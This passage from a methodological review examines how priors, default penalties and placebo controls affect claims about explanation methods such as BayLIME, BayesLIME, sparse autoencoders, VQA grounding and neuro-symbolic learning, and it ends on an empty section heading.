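| Prior mean (income, savings) | Average coefficients | Standard deviation | Runs with income first | Kendall's W |
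|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.06 | 72% | 0.20 |
| 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.02 | 72% | 0.20 |
| 0.30, 0.25 (correct) | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.02 | 96% | 0.85 |
| 0.10, 0.40 (wrong) | 0.17, 0.35 | 0.02 | 0% | 1.00 |

The wrong prior gets the best consistency score because it favors savings so strongly that the remaining noise almost never reverses the order. With the correct prior, the gap is only 0.05, so noise can reverse the order more easily.

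The zero prior makes the coefficients a third as variable but leaves the ranking just as unstable, because it shrinks the gap between the features' coefficients as much as it shrinks the noise. Shrinkage is uniform only if the features vary independently and on the same scale across the copies. Otherwise, ridge regression shrinks some combinations of features more than others, which can change the ranking.

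A score that uses distances between coefficients instead of ranks would also improve under the zero prior. Multiplying every coefficient by 1/3 divides these distances by three, so a researcher could make any explanation appear more stable by changing its units.

### Three effects of one component

Shrinkage pulls an explanation towards the prior mean, which reduces variation between runs. The amount of shrinkage depends on the prior's strength, and it would occur with any prior mean. Whether it makes the explanation more accurate depends on how noisy the estimate from the data is and how far the prior mean is from the truth.

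When papers credit a prior, they usually mean that it adds information. A prior adds information only if its mean is closer to the truth than an arbitrary one would be. Even then, the information comes from a source such as access to the model's internals or extra runs of the model, and a baseline method without that source is at a disadvantage.

The remaining effect comes from the search. Suppose a researcher tunes LIME over ten kernel widths σ, and tunes a version with a prior over the same ten widths combined with five strengths λ, including zero. The larger grid contains all of LIME's settings, so if s is the selection score and higher is better,

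max over σ and λ of s(σ, λ) ≥ max over σ of s(σ, 0)

The tuned method can never score below its prior-free version on the tuning data, provided both use the same random copies. This holds even if the prior mean is random noise, because the search can set the prior's strength λ to zero when the prior hurts and keep the prior when it happens to help on those inputs. The guarantee doesn't extend to fresh inputs. It also doesn't hold for random search over a continuous range, which can draw a strength close to zero but practically never exactly zero.

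Even with 50 trials, LIME would still be less flexible, because it can adjust only the kernel width. A better baseline would use a zero-mean prior with the same range of strengths. Standard LIME has a ridge penalty, whereas BayLIME with λ set to zero is unpenalised least squares, so a search over λ that goes down to zero doesn't quite include standard LIME.

One way to avoid this advantage is to choose the strength without using the selection score. BayLIME's uninformative version does this by setting λ and α to the values that make the observed outputs most probable.

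### BayLIME's results on consistency and kernel width

Zhao and colleagues measured consistency on house-price data and on images, explaining each house-price instance 200 times. LIME's consistency, measured by Kendall's W, was very low with fewer than about 200 copies and rose with more. The uninformative version of BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME. The informative versions were more consistent, and their consistency was higher at a ratio of 200 than at 20.

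The formula predicts this for any fixed prior mean, right or wrong. For some settings, the consistency of the informative versions first fell and then rose as the number of copies grew. With very few copies, the explanation is almost entirely the prior mean, which is identical in every run. So BayLIME could be most consistent when its explanation contained the least information about the prediction.

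The prior mean in these experiments was the average of earlier LIME explanations for similar inputs, and the number of those inputs set λ. Producing those explanations took extra runs of the model, so the two methods don't use the same amount of computation at equal n. Such averages may well contain useful information, but they also include any error that LIME makes on all the similar inputs.

To measure robustness to the kernel width, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of widths. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference in width, and they compared methods by the median ratio. LIME and BayLIME with uninformative priors were again similar, while informative priors clearly improved robustness. Here too, the prior mean was fixed in advance, so it didn't change with the width.

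A prior can also make an explanation more sensitive to the kernel width, because the width changes w, which changes the prior's weight. With λ/α = 200 and 1,000 copies, raising w from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the prior's weight from 50 to 20 percent. If the prior mean is far from the data estimate, the explanation changes even when the data estimate stays the same.

### BayLIME's results on faithfulness

The faithfulness experiments are better evidence that the prior adds information. Deletion, insertion and the overlap score below depend only on how the features rank, so shrinking every coefficient equally can't improve these scores.

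In one experiment the prior came from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients and feature maps in an image classifier's last convolutional layer. Zhao and colleagues averaged the heatmap within each of LIME's patches and rescaled it to match LIME's coefficients. They tested three classifiers with 50 to 500 copies per explanation, using 1,000 ImageNet images for each number of copies. BayLIME had better deletion and insertion scores than LIME, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP at about 100 to 400 copies, which they considered the practical range. Its lead over LIME shrank as the number of copies grew, because the prior had less weight.

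Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, while LIME uses only inputs and outputs. The gain therefore shows that combining two sources of information can beat either alone, with little extra running time. It doesn't show that the Bayesian formula is the best way to combine them, or how much of Grad-CAM's detail was necessary. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle, so a prior that merely favoured central patches might also have helped. A placebo prior, which keeps the original prior's form and strength without its information, can test this.

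The prior's strength, λ, was set by a formula instead of a search. The formula multiplies the number of feature maps by the ratio of the last layer's width to the image's width. For the InceptionV3 network, this gives 2,048 × 8/299, or 54.8. The rationale was that each feature map resembles one perturbed copy of the image. This analogy is loose, but a fixed formula prevents λ from being tuned on the deletion score. The baselines were set up less carefully. Kernel SHAP ran on its default settings and did noticeably worse than LIME and BayLIME throughout.

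The other experiment had something close to a known answer. Zhao and colleagues explained two traffic-sign classifiers with backdoors, which an attacker had trained to misclassify any image containing a small trigger pattern. They took the prior from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such triggers. They then measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the true trigger (the shared area divided by the combined area) and the average distance from the highlighted area to the trigger, and averaged both scores over 500 attacked images.

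| Attack | Score | NeuralCleanse alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet | Distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME improved on LIME's overlap by a modest 0.021 and 0.038, and the averages are reported without standard errors. Most of BayLIME's overlap came from LIME's evidence, as the prior alone missed the BadNet trigger completely. On distance, the prior alone was best for both attacks, and adding LIME's evidence made the result worse. The better method depends on whether the user needs the exact pixels or only the right corner of the image.

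The distance scores suggest how a prior with zero overlap could still raise the overlap. NeuralCleanse had marked a spot near the trigger, and Zhao and colleagues spread its result over the surrounding pixels before using it as the prior mean. They did this because NeuralCleanse searches for the smallest possible trigger, and its raw result would have left out nearby pixels. The spreading is sensible, but it builds in further knowledge about triggers and adds another setting, the width of the spread.

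### The missing comparisons and the problem of bad priors

DLIME and ALIME are other versions of LIME that aim to make repeated explanations agree. DLIME replaces the random copies with deterministic ones, and ALIME uses an autoencoder to weight the copies. Zhao and colleagues did not test BayLIME against them, arguing that a comparison would not be sensible because neither can represent prior knowledge.

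This would be a good reason not to credit a win over DLIME to the Bayesian formula alone, but it is a weak reason to leave DLIME out. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM can't represent prior knowledge either, and the paper compares BayLIME with all three. DLIME matters most for the consistency claim, because a method with no randomness gives the same ranking on every rerun, so its Kendall's W is 1 even without a prior. Fixing LIME's random seed would have the same result. A reader who sees these alternatives next to BayLIME will ask whether consistency is useful without accuracy.

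Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make BayLIME "consistently and robustly bad". They argue that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good, but that a prior is evidence, and it is unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason. They leave finding trustworthy priors to a separate engineering effort. They call it cheating to choose a prior because its explanations look good to people.

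The answer is a reasonable defence of Bayesian inference, but it barely addresses λ. A prior treated as evidence should get the weight it deserves, and a ratio of 200 gives it as much weight as 200 full-weight copies. If it deserves the weight of only 20, BayLIME gives the prior too much weight against good data. Consistency and robustness to the kernel width cannot reveal the mistake, since both improve as λ grows. The objection to cheating also applies to tuning, because a researcher who picks the prior by its deletion score has chosen it for the result it gives.

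### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which use Bayesian regression to measure uncertainty, not to bring in outside knowledge. Their prior has a mean of zero and is as strong as a ridge penalty of 1, and the paper's formula for ordinary LIME includes the same penalty. The posterior mean therefore equals LIME's coefficients when both methods use the same perturbed copies and weights. The Bayesian version adds a credible interval, a range that should contain the coefficient with a stated probability.

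"Reliable Post hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability" reports that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are on average 53 percent more stable than LIME and SHAP when the input changes slightly. The prior can't explain this, because it doesn't change the coefficients. The likely cause is a difference in how the perturbed copies of the input were chosen. All the methods used the same number of copies, but the Bayesian methods used focused sampling, which favors copies whose outputs the current linear model predicts with the most uncertainty, while LIME and SHAP used their standard sampling. Fitting ordinary LIME to the copies that BayesLIME selected would give the same explanations, and presumably the same stability.

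The user study by Slack and colleagues has a similar complication. They generated explanations of 15 handwritten digits with different numbers of copies, then kept the LIME explanation with the best fit and the BayesLIME explanation with the lowest estimated error. When they masked the most important features, 31 participants misread 25.7 percent of the digits under LIME's masks and 30.7 percent under BayesLIME's. Since the two methods share their coefficients, the difference is evidence for the selection score, but not for or against the prior.

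The intervals were mostly accurate. With 100 copies, BayesLIME's 95 percent intervals contained the reference value in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the dataset or class. The reference values came from the same method with 10,000 copies, so this test checks for sampling noise but not faithfulness. The intervals became less accurate when Slack and colleagues put a strong prior on the noise level, giving it the weight of 100 observations. Coverage fell to 72 percent with the prior centred on a tiny variance, while a prior centred on a large variance made the intervals so wide that they always contained the reference value.

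The claim that the posterior mean matches the original method may not hold for Kernel SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee's proof requires a penalty of zero and the formula in Slack and colleagues' paper has a penalty of 1. That penalty is nearly harmless in LIME, but it could dominate the result in Kernel SHAP, where the weights can be tiny. With 20 features, a copy that keeps half of them has a weight of about one millionth, so a penalty of 1 would outweigh even thousands of such copies unless the software rescales the weights.

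### Default penalties in LIME and SHAP software

Most researchers get their baselines from a software library, and its defaults may include priors that their papers never mention. LIME's documentation gives ridge regression as the default without stating the penalty. The usual value is 1, which is also the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge*, while Xplique's *Lime* uses a ridge penalty of 2. The R package behind iml's *LocalModel* uses an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to exactly zero. This corresponds to a different prior, with a sharp peak at zero.

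The difference between a penalty of 1 and one of 2 hardly matters with thousands of nearby copies, but it matters more when copies are few or far from the original input. If wn is 5, the one-feature formula gives the prior a weight of 17 percent with a penalty of 1 and 29 percent with a penalty of 2. Two experiments could both be reported as running LIME on its defaults and still have used noticeably different priors.

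LIME also limits the number of features in an explanation. The default is 10 for tables and 100,000 for images, which is effectively no limit for images. Changing the limit can also change how LIME selects features. If the limit is six or lower, LIME adds features one at a time. If it is higher, LIME fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.

Kernel SHAP's software includes the feature-selection step that Patel had to switch off. According to SHAP's documentation, this step chooses features with a lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, and then corrects the chosen coefficients for the shrinkage. Before version 0.47.0, the software by default selected features by a statistical criterion if the sampled groups covered less than 20 percent of all possible groups, and otherwise kept every feature. Since that version, it keeps the top ten features by default.

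Updating the library can therefore change a baseline method. With 12 features there are 4,096 possible groups, and the default is to sample 2,072, about half. The old default kept all 12 features, while the new one sets at least two attributions to exactly zero. With 30 features, at least 20 are zero. A deletion test then removes these features in an arbitrary order, so the baseline may score worse for reasons unrelated to Shapley values.

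A researcher can avoid feature selection by setting the number of selected features to the total number of features. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, another implementation, turns selection off when the penalty option is set to 0 or False. A paper should state the library version and the value of the option used.

### Reference inputs

A reference input is a prior only in the broad sense that it fixes an assumption before the method processes any evidence. It has no probability distribution and no strength. If SHAP's background data are all zeros, "missing" means zero. An applicant with no savings then matches the reference, so savings get an attribution of zero, however strongly the model depends on them. With a black reference image, black pixels likewise get an attribution of zero.

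More data doesn't weaken this assumption. In BayLIME's formula, by contrast, the prior's weight goes to zero as n grows, so every prior strength eventually leads to the same explanation. Running Kernel SHAP with more feature groups only makes the estimate for the chosen background more precise. More data doesn't remove the cap of ten features either. This kind of assumption has no strength that can be set to zero, so a researcher can only replace it with another one and see what changes.

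### Sparsity penalties and activation rules in sparse autoencoders

An SAE reconstructs an activation x as Dz, where D is the dictionary and z lists each feature's activity. Many SAEs minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty λR(z), where R(z) is usually the sum of the activities. This has the same form as BayLIME's expression, and the penalty again acts as a prior, giving z a probability proportional to exp(−λR(z)).

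*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for language, the prior treats the features at each token (a word or part of a word) as independent of those at every other token, and the expected number of active features as constant across tokens. This follows because the training objective adds up the penalties of all the tokens, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities.

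Lubana and colleagues' measurements on two language models conflict with both assumptions. Activations varied in more dimensions at later positions in a text than at earlier ones, which suggests that the model represents more as the text goes on. The preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80 percent of the variance of the current activation. They therefore propose a method that splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part, and assumes independence only for the new part.

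The effect of a wrong prior of this kind depends on its strength, as in BayLIME. With a penalty, an SAE can still keep a feature active over a whole paragraph if the feature improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, which applies equally at every token. A TopK SAE with K = 20 is stricter, since it can't use a 21st feature at token 500 even if the activation there needs 40. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in at least K dimensions, an SAE with low error must use different sets of features for neighbouring activations. As a result, one smooth concept can look like several unrelated ones.

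The activation rule, which turns the encoder's raw output into feature activities, also contains assumptions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out how concepts must be arranged under each rule for every feature to respond to a single concept.

| SAE | Activation rule | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sets negative values to zero | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
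| JumpReLU | sets values below a threshold to zero | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | keeps the K largest values | concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | compares distances to learned points and makes the activities sum to 1 | concepts are separate in distance |

They tested these assumptions on artificial clusters representing concepts. On a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of 1, which means no misses and no false alarms. On a cluster that no straight line could separate, they never exceeded 0.5. SpaDE, the paper's own design, scored 1 on both. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other SAEs adapted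 the number of active features to the cluster.

These results show that an architecture can hide a concept from an SAE. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is better in general, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties of their artificial data. Their comparison on real activations from an image model is fairer, because they searched for each SAE's learning rate separately. SpaDE's best features matched the ten image classes most closely there too. But image classes are mutually exclusive. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on such concepts and that SpaDE may mix up concepts that distance doesn't separate.

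*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the underlying choice as whether to treat concepts as directions or as points. If concepts are directions, an SAE can reconstruct an activation of any size by increasing a feature's activity. If they are points, every reconstruction lies between the points in the dictionary, as with SpaDE, whose feature activities always sum to 1. An experimenter who switches from TopK to SpaDE changes both the assumption and the encoder. BayLIME's prior can be removed by setting λ, but neither of these assumptions has such a setting, so a comparison of the two SAEs can't include a version without a prior.

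## Controls that test whether a prior caused the gain

A researcher can create controls for BayLIME by weakening its prior, removing it, or filling it with other values, while keeping the rest of the method the same. If the full method beats a control, the features they share can't explain the gain. The table lists six controls for a method like BayLIME, whose prior has a mean μ₀ and a strength λ.

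| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation ruled out if the full method still wins |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | sets λ to zero | the rest of the method produced the gain |
| Uninformative prior | sets μ₀ to zero and keeps λ | shrinkage towards zero produced it |
| Placebo prior | shuffles the values in μ₀ and keeps λ | any uneven prior mean would have worked |
| Prior alone | uses μ₀ as the explanation, with no perturbed copies | the prior's source was already as good |
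| Tuned average | averages the source's scores with LIME's | any way of combining the two would have worked |
| Shared information | gives LIME the same information or computation | LIME lost only because it lacked them |

The controls a paper needs depend on its claim. To claim that a prior's content is useful, a paper needs the uninformative prior and the placebo. To claim that a Bayesian formula is a good way to use that content, it also needs the tuned average.

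### Why removing the prior is not enough

In the invented loan model, the true effects are 0.30 for income, 0.25 each for savings and repayment history, and 0 for age. Suppose LIME uses so few perturbed copies that each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.30 across runs, and every prior gets 2/3 of the weight. The table gives the root-mean-square error of a coefficient. For the shuffled prior, this error is averaged over all possible shuffles.

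| Prior mean | Error |
|---|---|
| No prior | 0.30 |
| 0 for every feature | 0.18 |
| True values, shuffled | 0.15 |
| 0.20 for every feature | 0.13 |
| True values | 0.10 |

A prior set to the true values cut the error by 0.20 compared with no prior, while a prior with those values shuffled cut it by 0.15. About three quarters of the gain therefore does not depend on knowing which feature has which effect. The shuffled prior also beats the zero prior, because shuffling preserves the average effect of 0.20, which is information about the model. The true-value prior alone would have no error in this example, so adding LIME's evidence only makes the explanation worse.

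A placebo such as a shuffled prior can also make the real prior look too good. If LIME's estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.06, the shuffled prior would raise the error from 0.06 to 0.11. Any decent prior would then beat the placebo, but so would using no prior at all. A paper should therefore report results for both a shuffled prior and no prior.

### How to build a placebo prior

The hard part of designing a control is deciding which information to remove from the prior. In BayLIME's image experiments, the prior came from a Grad-CAM heatmap averaged within each patch of the image. Shuffling the values among the patches removes the information about this particular image, but it also removes two general features of heatmaps: neighbouring patches have similar values, and the middle tends to be bright. Using the heatmap of a different, randomly chosen image keeps both features. If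 BayLIME does better with the original prior than with the shuffled one, but only as well as with heatmaps from other images, then most of the benefit came from general information about where objects appear in photographs.

Researchers can test the placebo at two strengths and report both results with little extra work. Keeping λ at the value chosen for the real prior holds the amount of shrinkage constant. But if the researcher tuned λ for the real prior, the placebo should also get its own search with the same budget, because the larger search space can produce a gain by itself. That search may set the placebo's λ close to zero, which would suggest that the placebo's content is harmful at any useful strength.

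One shuffle can give a misleading result by chance, so the researcher should repeat the procedure. If the content of the prior makes no difference, the real arrangement has only a 1 in 20 chance of ranking above 19 random ones. BayLIME can reuse the same perturbed copies and model outputs for every placebo, since changing μ₀ only requires solving the linear equations again. Only the deletion and insertion tests need further runs of the model.

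### Which controls BayLIME has

The BayLIME results in the previous section include three of these comparisons, at least in part. LIME serves as the version without a prior, apart from its weak ridge penalty. Grad-CAM and NeuralCleanse serve as the prior alone.

BayLIME's uninformative version is close to the zero-mean control, but it fits the prior's strength to the perturbed copies. Its tie with LIME therefore doesn't show how a zero-mean prior would perform with λ/α fixed at 200.

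Those results do not address the other controls, the most important of which is the placebo. Zhao and colleagues argue that a prior mean can "average out" the effects of random copies and kernel width, and that it normally adds information. Any fixed prior mean, even a shuffled one, would average out those effects just as well, so only the faithfulness results need a placebo to test whether the prior's information helped.

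Comparing BayLIME with a tuned average would test its Bayesian formula. The researcher rescales the Grad-CAM scores g to match LIME's coefficients β̂, picks a weight a on separate images, and reports a·g + (1 − a)·β̂. With a single feature, BayLIME reduces to this average, but its formula adjusts a automatically. With λ/α = 200 and full-weight copies, a falls from 2/3 at 100 copies to 1/3 at 400. A good test would therefore tune a at 100 copies and reuse it at 400, where BayLIME should do better if its automatic weighting works.

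For the consistency tests, sharing information mostly means giving LIME the computation used for the earlier explanations that formed the prior mean. If there were ten of these with 100 copies each, plain LIME would get 1,100 copies for the new input instead of 100. Its standard deviation across runs would fall by a factor of about 3.3, slightly more than the factor of 3 from a prior with a weight of 2/3. BayLIME has an advantage if the earlier explanations are already available, since it can reuse them without further computation.

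### Human attention in visual question answering

The clearest historical example of a placebo comes from visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about photographs. VQA models often give the most common answer to a type of question without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises this by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. For instance, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set, while the test set has more "yes" answers.

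Two methods, HINT and SCR, were designed to fix the problem by training the model to use the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each region of the picture. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of the regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most influences the correct answer influences a wrong answer even more. The human judgements thus act as a prior on the model's gradient explanation. The baseline model, UpDn, had an accuracy of 40.1 percent, compared with published accuracies of 46.7 percent for HINT and 49.5 percent for SCR.

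Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, kept the two training procedures and replaced the human marks. In one condition they inverted the importance scores, so that the model learned to look at irrelevant regions. In another they gave each region a random score that stayed fixed throughout training. In a third they drew new random scores in every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, the ordinary dataset with the same common answers in training and testing.

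| Regions marked as important | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human-marked | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, replacing the human marks changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the gains over UpDn were 8 to 9 points. Shrestha and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions (p ≥ 0.3). A non-significant test doesn't prove that the conditions are equal, so the stronger argument is that the differences were small. The rerun of HINT with human marks scored 1.5 points above its published result, a larger change than any caused by the choice of regions.

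They concluded that the extra training worked as regularisation, reducing the model's reliance on which answers were common in the training set. The pattern of errors supports this. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1 percent to 65.2 with HINT and 70.3 with SCR, while accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on using the right part of the image, stayed between 11 and 14 percent. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0 percent to between 69.6 and 75.9. On VQAv2, where favouring common answers helps, every version did worse than UpDn.

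To test this explanation, they designed a regulariser with no marks of any kind. It adds a penalty that pushes the model's score for every possible answer towards zero, whether or not the answer is correct. Applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, it reached 48.9 percent on VQA-CPv2. It reached 48.5 with a new 1 percent drawn in each pass and 48.2 with all the data. This is the equivalent of an uninformative prior, and it performed about as well as HINT and SCR. (The weight of this penalty is 1 in the main text and 2 in the appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.)

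The overall averages, however, hide differences between question types. With SCR, human marks gave 48.0 percent accuracy on questions other than yes/no and counting, against 45.1 with random marks. On yes/no questions, random marks did better, with 74.7 percent against 70.3. HINT showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Random marks also reduced SCR's training accuracy more, to about 70 percent, against 75.9 with human marks. Perhaps the random marks regularised more strongly, in which case the placebo did not match the real prior in strength. Shrestha and colleagues had adjusted SCR's settings because the original ones worked less well for them, but a stricter test would tune the penalty weight separately for human and random marks. The paper gives no standard deviations for these question types, so the differences may also be noise.

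Training with the human marks barely changed which regions most influenced the models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show that relying on the right regions is useless. Even after this training, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's.

A later paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), accepts that better use of the image did not cause the gains, but questions the test. It reports that about 72 percent of UpDn's correct answers on VQA-CPv2 came without proper reliance on the relevant regions. If a model can pass the test without looking in the right place, it may gain little by looking there. The paper also cites later studies, with more careful measures, in which reliance on relevant regions did predict correct answers. The placebo result therefore refutes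 the explanation given for HINT and SCR, but the value of human guidance remains open and needs a better test.

### Removing an ordering prior

In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) used a prior to recover hidden concepts. In their clearest experiment, a network receives two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The goal is to recognise each digit, but the sum doesn't determine whether the digits are 3 and 5 or 5 and 3. A network can therefore get nearly every sum right while misidentifying the digits.

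Their prior multiplies the weight of each combination of concepts c by

exp(−β Σ λⱼ vⱼ(c))

where vⱼ(c) measures how badly c violates rule j, λⱼ is the weight of that rule, and β is the overall strength of the prior. The full prior includes rules that each position holds one digit, rules about odd and even digits, and a soft rule that the smaller digit comes first. Song and Hoehndorf removed these rules one group at a time. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

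| Prior | F1 score for the digits | Accuracy of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.498 | 0.988 |
| Without ordering | 0.260 | 0.986 |
| Also without odd and even | 0.211 | 0.986 |
| Empty | 0.222 | 0.986 |

Removing the ordering rule almost halved the F1 score, and the other rules contributed little. With an empty prior, the new method scored about the same as two existing methods, DPL (0.215) and SPL (0.213), so its gain over them probably came from the prior rather than the rest of the method.

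They also varied β, the strength of the prior, while keeping everything else the same. The F1 score rose with β and then levelled off. On a driving dataset with concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian", the score was 0.332 with β at zero and 0.361 or 0.362 at every strength from 0.25 to 4, so the result on that dataset doesn't depend on careful tuning of β. But a rising curve alone can't show whether the gain comes from the prior's content or from regularisation, since a placebo can also improve a score as its strength grows. Plotting a second curve for the placebo would make the sweep more informative.

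Removing the ordering rule removes both its content and its 45 penalties. One placebo could keep all 45 penalties but choose at random which order to penalise for each pair of digits. Another could reverse the rule, always favouring the larger digit first. Since the sum is the same in either order, the reversed rule should push the network towards swapped digits just as strongly. The paper reports neither test, but it does report that deleting soft rules at random gradually worsened the final decoded digits, and that adding a rule that favours a wrong solution biased them towards it. The second result shows that content matters, at least for the decoding step.

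The experiment is close to a best case for a prior, because Song and Hoehndorf sorted the digit pairs so that the smaller digit came first, as the prior assumes. They acknowledge that the prior is deliberately task-specific. Their result shows that the method can use a correct fact missing from the labels, but not that such facts are available in practice.

It also matters whether the other methods were given this fact. According to the paper, one competitor, HardPC, treated the same rules as strict constraints, and it scored 0.267. DPL and SPL had no ordering rule. A simple way to give SPL this information would be to sort the two digits it predicts, which would correct every answer where they are only swapped.

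The prior alone would be a useful control for the decoded digits, which reached an F1 score of 0.915. The decoder combines the network's output with the predicted sum and the prior, so some of that score may not require recognising the digits individually. If digits are drawn uniformly, someone who knows only the sum can guess both digits in the right order 19 percent of the time. Knowing that the smaller digit comes first raises this to 36 percent. For a similar reason, Song and Hoehndorf use the network's direct output as their main measure, so that the network isn't credited with the decoder's contribution.

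### Placebo concepts

A placebo can also be a concept that the explanation should ignore. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, train a network to explain actions through concepts such as "climb" and "dive", and add a placebo concept in one of their ablations. Such a concept has no bearing on the correct action, so a good method should give it almost no effect on the output. If a model had four real concepts and one placebo, all with equal effects, the placebo would account for 20 percent of the total. Unlike a shuffled prior, this tests for false positives, so a method could pass it and still get no benefit from its prior.

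Rountree and colleagues' method has two built-in assumptions about absent concepts. The architecture gives each concept a vector whose length shrinks to zero when the concept is absent, and extra training losses penalise any remaining effect of absent concepts. They also ran the same architecture without the extra losses. In an aircraft-control task, concepts that were actually present carried 50.0 percent of the total effect for an earlier method, 88.1 percent for the new architecture alone and 94.5 percent with the losses added. The losses account for 6.4 points of the 44.5-point gain, and those 6.4 points are about three standard errors over ten seeds, so their effect is probably real. In a car-racing task, the losses added only 2.3 points, about one standard error.

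Corrupting some of the concept labels works like a partial placebo. In the aircraft ablations, corrupting 10 percent of the labels lowered the share of the effect carried by present concepts from 97.3 to 71.6 percent, while the accuracy of the concept predictions hardly changed. The result therefore depends on what the labels contain, and would be hard to explain by regularisation alone.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

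Since an SAE can't do without its sparsity prior, a researcher can instead stop part of the SAE from learning and see whether the scores fall. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three such controls:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder, which decides when features are active, learns.
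- In the frozen encoder, random directions determine what activates each feature, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each feature's direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of text, mainly using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. In the headline results, the gaps between the best control and a fully trained SAE look small. The control scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for interpretability (a version of autointerp), 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (from RAVEL).

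But no single control achieved all these scores. The table gives the results for one design, BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

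The soft-frozen decoder produced the 0.73 for causal editing, and the strictly frozen versions scored much lower. Picking the best control separately for each metric also gives the controls several chances at a lucky score. In significance tests across two language models, the fully trained SAE was better than a frozen version in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

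The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than Korznikov and colleagues conclude. They calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any given feature, and infer that the SAE makes only vanishingly small adjustments. But Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to a given feature. By turning as far as the limit allows, such a direction can reach about 0.6, which is a poor match for the feature but far better than chance.

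Tightening the limit gives further evidence that this freedom matters for causal editing. The score fell from 0.728 at a limit of 0.8 to 0.712 at 0.9 and 0.681 at 0.95. With the decoder fully frozen from the same type of random start, it was 0.562. Korznikov and colleagues describe the scores as largely stable across the three limits, which is fair given standard deviations of around 0.04, but the frozen-decoder result suggests a real trend.

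The causal editing score averages success in changing one fact with success in preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On the language model Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE failed to learn and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. This small gap is therefore little evidence about the controls. In the table, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above.

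The frozen controls cast more doubt on sparse probing. On that test, where chance is also 0.5, the frozen decoder kept 87 percent of the trained SAE's lead over chance. The remaining gap of 0.029 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin's audit found necessary for a reliable difference between two SAEs, each evaluated once. The frozen decoder probably did this well because, among 73,728 features, some will happen to track a concept even if their directions are random. But it also had some information about the data, because its random directions followed the covariance of real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, sparse probing fell to 0.669 and explained variance to 0.430.

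### Would separate tuning change the SAE result?

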